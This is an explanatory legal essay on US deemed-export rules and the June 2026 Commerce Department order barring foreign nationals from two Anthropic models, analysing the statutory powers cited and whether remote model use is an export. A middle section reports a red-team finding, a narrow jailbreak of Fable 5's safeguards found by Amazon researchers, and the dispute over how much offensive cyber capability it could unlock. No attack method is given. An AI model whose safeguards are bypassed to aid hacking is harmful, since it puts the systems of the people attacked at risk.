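# Restricting foreign nationals' access to frontier AI research: legal powers, counterproliferation precedents and rights of appeal

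## How can access to an AI model inside the United States count as an export?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreign countries and foreign people. Most of them concern shipments across a border, but United States law also covers some transfers inside the country. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the same office, the law treats the transfer as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The concept long predates modern AI, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on it, among other powers, to bar every foreign national from two models built by Anthropic.

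### Holding a model and using one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It works by using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes weights as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of the model. If someone takes the weights, the developer can no longer monitor how that person uses the model, filter its answers or switch it off.

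Most users have only remote access: they type a prompt, the model runs on the developer's servers, and an answer comes back over the internet. They don't see the weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The developer keeps the model and can close the account. Both kinds of access exist inside a laboratory, where an engineer on the training team may be able to copy the weight files while a colleague in sales only prompts the hosted model.

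Model weights fit export law fairly well because they are something one person can transfer to another. Remote use of a model looks more like a service, and the Commerce Department's export rules mostly do not cover services.

### Where the rules come from

Three departments share responsibility for these controls (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Treasury runs economic sanctions. The State Department controls weapons through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military or similar uses, and is mainly responsible for commercial AI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

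Before the Second World War, American export controls mostly covered arms. They expanded to commercial goods during the war, and Congress continued them in peacetime through the Export Control Act of 1949. Export Administration Acts followed in 1969 and 1979. After the 1979 act lapsed, presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force until the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization act.

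The deemed export rule was in the regulations by 2001, under the older statutes. A copy of the EAR from that year on the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, contains the rule, with the same exemptions for permanent residents and protected individuals that apply now. In 2018 Congress included deemed exports in ECRA's definition of an export.

### From an item to a license

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, every item in the United States and every item of US origin abroad is "subject to the EAR", apart from a list of exclusions. This means that BIS may regulate the item, even if it is as ordinary as an office chair, but it does not automatically mean that a license is required.

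The license requirement usually comes from the Commerce Control List, on which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each sensitive item a classification number. That number and the destination together determine whether an exporter needs a license. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are labeled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license. BIS can still require one because of who will receive the item or what the recipient will do with it.

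Model weights had an entry on the list for less than two years, and BIS never enforced it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Exporters would have needed a license for every country, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS rescinded it on November 19, 2026. The rescission also removed entry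 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A license requirement for weights now has to come from the rules on end users and end uses, or from a direct notice to the company that holds them.

An export includes sending or carrying an item out of the country in any manner. It also includes "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a deemed export. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so it matters how the law classifies model weights. BIS classified them as technology in 2025 (the "E" in 4E091 marks a technology entry), and the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

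### Who is a foreign person

Citizenship alone does not settle the matter. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule applies to every foreign national except someone who has

- US permanent residence (a green card),
- US citizenship by naturalization, or
- the status of a protected individual under immigration law, which includes refugees and people with asylum.

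Everyone else is a foreign person, even if they have lived in the country lawfully for years. This includes students, visiting scholars, diplomats, tourists and engineers on work visas. The category also includes foreign companies and other organizations.

Work visas matter most for AI laboratories. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, lists those affected as H-1B, L-1, O-1 and TN workers, J-1 exchange visitors, and foreign graduates in practical training on student visas. An employer petitioning for an H-1B worker must certify on the immigration form either that it needs no export license to share its technology with that person or that it will get one before giving access. Civil fines under the EAR can reach roughly $374,000 or more per violation, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

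Under the EAR, the release counts as an export to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and so does one who kept Chinese citizenship but has since gained permanent residence in Canada. The 2001 text used the vaguer phrase "home country or countries". By then or soon after, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had adopted the most recent status as its policy, which it codified in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Four commenters raised problems with that rule, particularly that permanent residency in a foreign country is hard to establish. BIS agreed that the comments had merit but deferred the question.

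If a case is unclear, for example because the person may have links to a missile program, the company should ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Officials then weigh the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports*. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. Under ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's compliance guide, *Key Definitions*. A release to the Chinese-born Canadian would therefore count as an export to both China and Canada.

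### What counts as a release

A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone shares such technology with them in speech or writing. The earlier definition covered visual inspection of US-origin equipment and facilities. BIS dropped that wording in 2016 because seeing a machine does not necessarily teach the visitor anything about how to build it. BIS also explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because by definition it reveals nothing. Giving a foreign employee a badge that opens the server room therefore does not, by itself, release technology to that employee.

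If an intruder breaks into a database, for instance with a stolen password, and takes controlled technology, BIS attributes the release to the intruder and not to the company that stored the files, unless the company conspired with the thief. Unclassified technology can cross borders without counting as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to BIS's standards and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo.

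The export rules were not written with chatbots in mind, and lawyers dispute whether prompting a hosted model releases any technology. Rozenshtein reports that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would address the gap in the rules on remote use by extending export jurisdiction to foreign remote access to controlled US technology.

BIS regulates remote access to chips by controlling their sale and use. Companies in China could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. The chip rules did not cover these rentals, as the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same November rule that removed the weights entry, now requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that supplies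 computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Because the rule controls the chips, BIS did not have to call the customer's remote session an export, and the rule does not settle whether a prompt to a hosted model is one.

### What falls outside, and what needs no application

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to published material, meaning unclassified technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction, whether from a library, an open conference or a public website. This exclusion applies whatever the subject, with narrow exceptions, chiefly for encryption software and files for making guns. It also covers a draft paper shared with co-authors or journal reviewers, including foreign ones, if the aim is to publish it.

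The EAR has a separate exclusion for fundamental research, which BIS defines as scientific, engineering or mathematical work of the kind that researchers normally publish and share widely, done without any agreement to withhold results for commercial or security reasons. Companies as well as universities can do such research. But once a frontier laboratory decides to keep a training method secret, the method becomes subject to the EAR, even if the same finding would have been exempt in a journal article. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled material used in a project. If a company lent controlled weights to a university team, the weights would remain subject to the EAR even though the team's paper would be exempt.

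Under a license exception, an item stays subject to the regulations and would ordinarily need a license, but BIS has approved certain transactions in advance, on conditions, so the exporter need not apply. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it would have let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries export closed weights without a license, except to arms-embargoed countries. Models whose weights were already widely available needed no exception, because the control did not apply to them. The exception disappeared with the rest of the rule.

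### Is-informed letters

BIS usually creates a license requirement by publishing a rule, which ECRA lets it do without first asking for public comment. It can instead send a single company a confidential is-informed letter, notifying it that it now needs a license for the transactions the letter describes. The requirement takes effect immediately. Although it is formally only a requirement to apply, the company must stop those transactions until BIS grants a license, which it may never do.

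The EAR place a few formal limits on such notices. Under the clause on foreign-made items, for instance, only two named officials can give a notice or direct someone else to give it. The notice can be oral, but a signed written notice must follow within two working days.

BIS used the tool on chip sales to China before anyone applied it to a model. On August 26, 2022, the government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a license, "effective immediately", to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to a Nvidia filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). This major change in American trade policy remained in private correspondence for five days, until Nvidia made the filing on August 31 because listed companies have to tell investors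 about such losses. Nvidia estimated that up to $400 million in sales were at risk, Fortune (2022) reported. Its competitor AMD also reported new restrictions. BIS followed with general rules on advanced chips that October.

### Three researchers in one laboratory

Suppose BIS has sent a laboratory a letter requiring a license to export one model's weights to any country. The laboratory keeps the weights secret, hosts the model on its own servers in the United States, and has published a paper on how the model works. Three researchers in its California office each copy the weights to a workstation, prompt the hosted model, and read the paper.

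| | Canadian on a work visa | Chinese national on a work visa | Chinese national with US permanent residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights | Deemed export to Canada; the laboratory needs a license | Deemed export to China; the laboratory needs a license | No deemed export |
| Prompts the hosted model | Legally disputed | Legally disputed | No deemed export on any reading |
| Reads the published paper | Not subject to the EAR | Not subject to the EAR | Not subject to the EAR |

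The answers on copying depend heavily on the letter. If it named only China, the Canadian could copy the weights freely, but the Chinese visa holder still could not. If BIS had sent no letter, copying by either visa holder would still be a deemed export, but the control list would not currently require the laboratory to get a license for it. Only the rules on particular end users and end uses could require one.

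As a permanent resident, the third researcher needs no license to work with the weights at her desk in California. But if she flies to Toronto with them on a laptop, that is an ordinary export to Canada, and under this letter it needs a license regardless of her citizenship or permanent residence.

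## What did the government order in June 2026, and how did the order end?

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. From then on, the company needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night. Lutnick relaxed the requirement for Mythos 5 on June 26 and withdrew it for both models on June 30.

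### The executive order of June 2

Officials had earlier floated a broader idea of barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models in general. Industry objections kept it out of the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to reporting by The Information cited in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

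*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited top AI executives to a signing in May, then abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no provision on the nationality of laboratory staff. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government.

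The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a license requirement on two of them. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes this as a stark contradiction. It is hard to disagree as a matter of policy, but the disclaimer is legally narrower than it looks. It limits only what agencies can do under that section, and a later clause preserves the departments' existing statutory powers. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act and its regulations, not on the executive order.

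### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had announced Mythos in April and warned about its hacking abilities. It gave the model only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for finding software vulnerabilities. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards to keep ordinary users from accessing the dangerous capabilities.

According to two accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had tested the model with the government and received its approval to deploy it. The source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government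 did not object.

Relations between the Trump administration and Anthropic were already bad. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is fighting in court. On the night of the shutdown, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers therefore saw the June letter as further punishment.

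The shutdown took about a day. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, called administration officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success. According to Axios's source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

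Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one.

### Whom the letter covered

In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick wrote, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this wording from a copy that Bloomberg News saw. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

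The unusual part was the scope. The requirement applied to every destination in the world and to every foreign national, wherever located. That took in

- customers abroad, including companies and cyber defenders in allied countries,
- foreign nationals working for American customers inside the United States, and
- Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in its US offices.

Some early coverage described the last group as Anthropic's "non-citizen employees", which is probably too wide. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as covering any "foreign person", a narrower category. On that reading, a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept working with the models in San Francisco, while a British colleague on a work visa could not.

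The order exempted no country. According to Axios, Anthropic already withheld its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, so the people who lost access were mostly in allied countries or in the United States.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he gave no facts to support this. Bloomberg reported that he had given no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details. Lawyers dispute whether the law he cited covers such restrictions.

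### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could legally have kept both models running for Americans, but it had "no effective way of verifying the nationality of its users" (Fortune, 2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, who have the same kind of internet address as Americans there. Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or immigration status of a user base it put at hundreds of millions of people, with criminal penalties if it got this wrong.

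Licensing offered no quick solution either. A deemed-export application ordinarily covers one foreign person and includes a resume, which officials assess for the risk of diversion. A company can file such applications for a few engineers, but not for the customers of a consumer service.

An employer can find out the immigration status of its staff far more easily than that of its customers. But the letter left Anthropic no discretion over its foreign employees, who could not use the models without a license. Rozenshtein noted that by barring them, the government might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

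### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's version in a post on X on Saturday, June 13, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Other officials added to the account anonymously through Axios. Anthropic gave its side on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The dispute is about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

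| | Sacks and administration officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester found | A bypass of the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted model, serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable | A narrow bypass that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known |
| Other companies' models | No threat to national security, because they do not reach the level of Mythos | Able to find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
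| What the government asked for | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| How Anthropic responded | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused, and the company did not take the matter seriously | It explained that the bypass was simple and showed no flaw in Fable's safety systems |
| What should happen next | Anthropic patches the flaw and the government lifts the control | The government clears up a misunderstanding and access returns |

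The government and Anthropic agree that someone got past a safeguard, and that Anthropic left Fable 5 running when officials first asked the company to stop. They disagree about how much the bypass could unlock.

Anthropic's argument rested mostly on the flaws found in the demonstration. If other public models can find the same flaws, an attacker gains nothing by using Fable. The officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards. A technique that finds minor bugs in one test might find worse ones in another, and Anthropic itself had considered the underlying model too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, although outside groups, government testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. It conceded that someone would probably find one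 eventually. It planned to ensure that bypasses were narrow or required a lot of resources, and to watch for them and shut them down quickly.

Outside opinion on the technical question favored Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked for the kind of help that software defenders need from AI every day. Anthropic gave her the report, so her assessment calls for some caution. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government.

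The government's position also had some support. Mayer Brown's lawyers called the order's worldwide scope unprecedented, but they thought the finding of a military-intelligence risk had a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported offensive abilities. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as something close to a munition.

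Anthropic's strongest argument is about the standard for recalling models. The company wrote that every safeguard in use in the industry has narrow weaknesses like this bypass, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all new releases. Sacks's account doesn't really answer this. An administration official told Axios that only models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, so that it could first harden its own national security systems, but that is a different reason from the one Sacks gave. If the purpose was to give the government time to harden its systems, patching the bypass would not have been enough to get the order lifted.

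A rule against foreign users also fits the complaint poorly, because a broken safeguard is just as useful to American criminals, whom the rule does nothing to stop, as to foreign ones. Export control happened to be a power Commerce could use within hours.

### Was SK Telecom the trigger?

The order may have had causes other than Amazon's report. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* quotes a Wired report that the order followed a dispute over SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Anthropic had given SK Telecom access to Mythos, and US officials alleged that the carrier had ties to China. Amazon's findings then seem to have made those concerns worse.

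SK Telecom joined Project Glasswing in early June, when Anthropic expanded the program. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. Nobody threatened export controls at that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Officials were more concerned about the carrier's parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in China, including in semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom does little business there, with about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024 and seven employees.

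Two anonymous White House officials told the Washington Post that the administration had been considering export controls on the models for several weeks before June 12, according to a summary in Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 companies and institutions for government approval and then added about 50 more. South Korea's three big carriers, including SK Telecom, denied any connection to the ban.

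If the two officials are right, Amazon's call gave the administration an occasion to use a measure it already had in mind, and Sacks's account of a reluctant response to one refusal is incomplete. The letter's stated concern, diversion to a foreign military, fits the officials' version reasonably well, because the SK Telecom dispute was also about who receives a model. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources and is mostly second-hand, and the administration may have had both reasons.

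### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Talks began almost immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, including at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. After two weeks Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and that appropriate safeguards against diversion were now in place. Neither he nor the company explained what had changed technically.

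The letter of June 26 removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 only, and only for certain recipients:

- the organizations named in an annex to the letter,
- the foreign employees of those organizations, and
- Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic described those approved as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else still needed a license, and nothing changed for Fable 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

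Oddly, for a few days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could again use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the version with safeguards. This makes some sense if officials cared most about how widely each model would spread, since Mythos went to a short list of known organizations and Fable to the general public. It also shows that the government didn't regard the foreign employees as an unmanageable risk, at least once it had reached an understanding with their employer. Under the second letter, a foreign national's access depended on her employer and no longer on her citizenship.

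On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a license for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

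The license requirement for Fable 5 lasted from June 12 to June 30. The requirement for Mythos 5 ended on June 26 for Anthropic's foreign staff. Accounts of the episode's length range from two weeks to nearly three, depending on whether they are based on the negotiations, the controls or the outage.

The withdrawal applied only to these two models and set no rule for later models from Anthropic or any other developer. Lutnick did not concede that the first letter had exceeded his powers.

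### What came after

The government was already dealing with OpenAI differently. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with officials. The government had asked OpenAI to start small after seeing its plans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

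As far as is publicly known, OpenAI agreed to a request and was not subject to a license requirement. But it agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, and Conner argues that no company in that position could treat such a request as optional. In his view, the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. A person familiar with the Anthropic letter had made a similar point to Axios in June, predicting that companies would not cross the White House again. There is no direct evidence that the government threatened OpenAI, so the argument relies on the timing and on what a sensible company would infer. I think an explicit threat would have been unnecessary, because the industry had just seen the government carry one out.

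Meanwhile, work on the voluntary framework was advancing. The Financial Times reported on July 1 that the government was in advanced talks with AI companies about standards for releasing new models, according to Reuters. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could have access to the models in the United States and abroad. For laboratories with many foreign researchers, access was the important point, because the June letter had shut some of those researchers out overnight.

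The White House has not published the framework, which it says it finalized on August 1. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the details. The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and it depends on cooperation that Chinese laboratories are unlikely to offer. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families.

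A columnist at Semafor agreed that secret tests don't inspire confidence, but suspected that the government had little to hide yet because the methods for evaluating these models are so immature. On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices, including the Commerce Department, under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

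The framework's text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Foreign researchers at the participating laboratories have no published rule to check for conditions on their own access, though their employers may know whether there are any.

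## Did export control law authorize the June order?

Export control law probably did not authorize the June order for most of the people it covered. Commerce has a fairly strong legal claim to control Anthropic's model weights, and so to restrict foreign employees who can copy them. Its claim to restrict people who only type prompts is weak, because BIS had been telling cloud companies since 2009 that using software on someone else's server is not an export of that software. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of going to court (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), but one of its customers sued.

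Lutnick's letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers military-intelligence risks. Both apply only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Export control law therefore authorized the order only if it provided a power that covered both the models and the danger, and if using a hosted model counted as an export.

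### The emerging-technology power

Congress wrote section 4817 for new technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (Akin Gump, 2018) describes it as a regular interagency process for identifying such technologies and adding controls on them to the EAR.

The statute, as published on FindLaw, sets out a two-step process. Under subsection (a), the President leads Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies in identifying the technologies. They must consider how a technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must include public notice and comment. Under subsection (b), Commerce then controls the "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It may start with interim controls, for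 example by "informing a person" that an export needs a license.

Those words are the government's best argument. Congress plainly expected Commerce to sometimes act by individual notice before a general rule was ready. If officials had to complete public comment before imposing any interim control, the power would be of little use against a model released to the public three days earlier.

But the statute offers interim controls as a way to control technology that the agencies have already identified, so Commerce can act without a general rule but still needs the identification. When Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order needed no interagency review, he was describing is-informed letters in general, which do not need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that license applications do, according to S&P Global. That may be right for letters under other provisions, but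 section 4817 has its own process. Commerce would need to point to an earlier identification that covers the two models, and neither Kessler's reported testimony nor the law firms' accounts of the letter mention one.

Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised the same problem in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass that process. They cited the wrong paragraph for the notice requirement, which is in subsection (a). Commerce also has little past practice to rely on. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

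The order's worldwide scope is a lesser difficulty. Section 4817 requires Commerce to consider the lists of restricted countries and the technology's likely end uses and end users when it sets the level of control. ECRA's statement of policy, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also calls for national security controls "tailored" to core technologies that could pose a serious threat. These passages make it harder to defend a control that treats a Canadian law office and a Russian spy agency alike, though neither forbids a worldwide control.

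### The military-intelligence rule

Section 744.22 of the EAR, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is much more specific about countries. It lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. They are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a group under broader US restrictions that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

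The definitions are narrow too. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. The rule names examples, such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A military-intelligence end use means developing, making, operating or maintaining military items in support of such an organization. For users outside the listed countries, only the named organizations count, so a hospital in Toronto or a bank in Seoul cannot be a military-intelligence end user.

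The government can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that the rule covers diversion, which usually goes through third parties. The text does not limit the license requirement to shipments bound for the listed countries. BIS can therefore require a license for some exports to Singapore, which the rule does not list, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company there.

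This is much harder to apply to everyone. "Specific exports" is an odd description of every transfer to every foreign person, and the risk of diversion has to be the reason for restricting them. Lutnick would need to explain how a British engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office creates an unacceptable risk of diversion to the GRU. Earlier letters on semiconductors imposed license requirements for specific counterparties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

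The licensing policy also fits the June order poorly. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which makes sense if the likely recipient is a hostile intelligence service. If that policy had been applied to the June order as written, BIS would have used the same presumption for Anthropic's Canadian and British staff.

The finding of risk has some support. Mythos reportedly found exploitable flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. An intelligence service would want such a tool. Reviewers at the National Security Agency were among those who raised concerns about jailbreaks, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon. He said that the Center for AI Standards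 and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, is responsible for the assessment work.

The government has disclosed little of that work. The Harvard Law Review points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. The four House members asked for the technical evaluations and asked whether other public models had the same capability. If other models did, controlling two Anthropic models would do little to keep the capability from the GRU.

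Commerce also had a power that fits the stated danger better. ECRA directs the President to control Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services, as well as exports, and a 2021 Bureau of Industry and Security rule added such controls to the EAR. A restriction on knowingly serving the GRU would apply whether or not a prompt is an export, but it would cover Anthropic's dealings with particular intelligence services, not its customers in general.

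### Three things the order could control

Even if one of the two powers applies, there still has to be an export. Rozenshtein separates three possible targets: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model. Whether there is an export depends on the target.

| Target | Who loses access | Is there an export? | What the government still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
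| Weights | Foreign staff who handle the files, and anyone abroad who receives them | Probably | That weights are "technology", and that the risk finding covers these people |
| Outputs | Foreign users who receive certain dangerous answers | Yes, if the answer is itself controlled technology | Which controlled item the answer helps someone develop, produce or use |
| Any access | Every foreign user | Probably not | That BIS's published position on cloud services does not apply |

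The letter covered all three. It required a license for the models themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as using export law against the "mere usage" of AI models.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

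BIS answered a similar question three times before chatbots were common.

In 2008 a company asked about cloud computing, in which customers run programs on a provider's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. However, sending customers nonpublic software or manuals to help them use the service would be an export. A provider also could not knowingly help with certain missile or chemical and biological weapons work, even through a service otherwise outside the EAR.

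In January 2011, BIS concluded that cloud companies do not need deemed-export licenses merely because their foreign administrators may be able to see controlled technology that customers have stored on the servers (Nixon Peabody, 2011).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses the situation most like a hosted model. It concerns an online store whose customers use all of an application's features on the provider's server and never download it. The Bureau found "no export of software", even when foreign government agencies used restricted encryption software this way. An agency that needed a license to receive a copy could use the same program on an American server without one.

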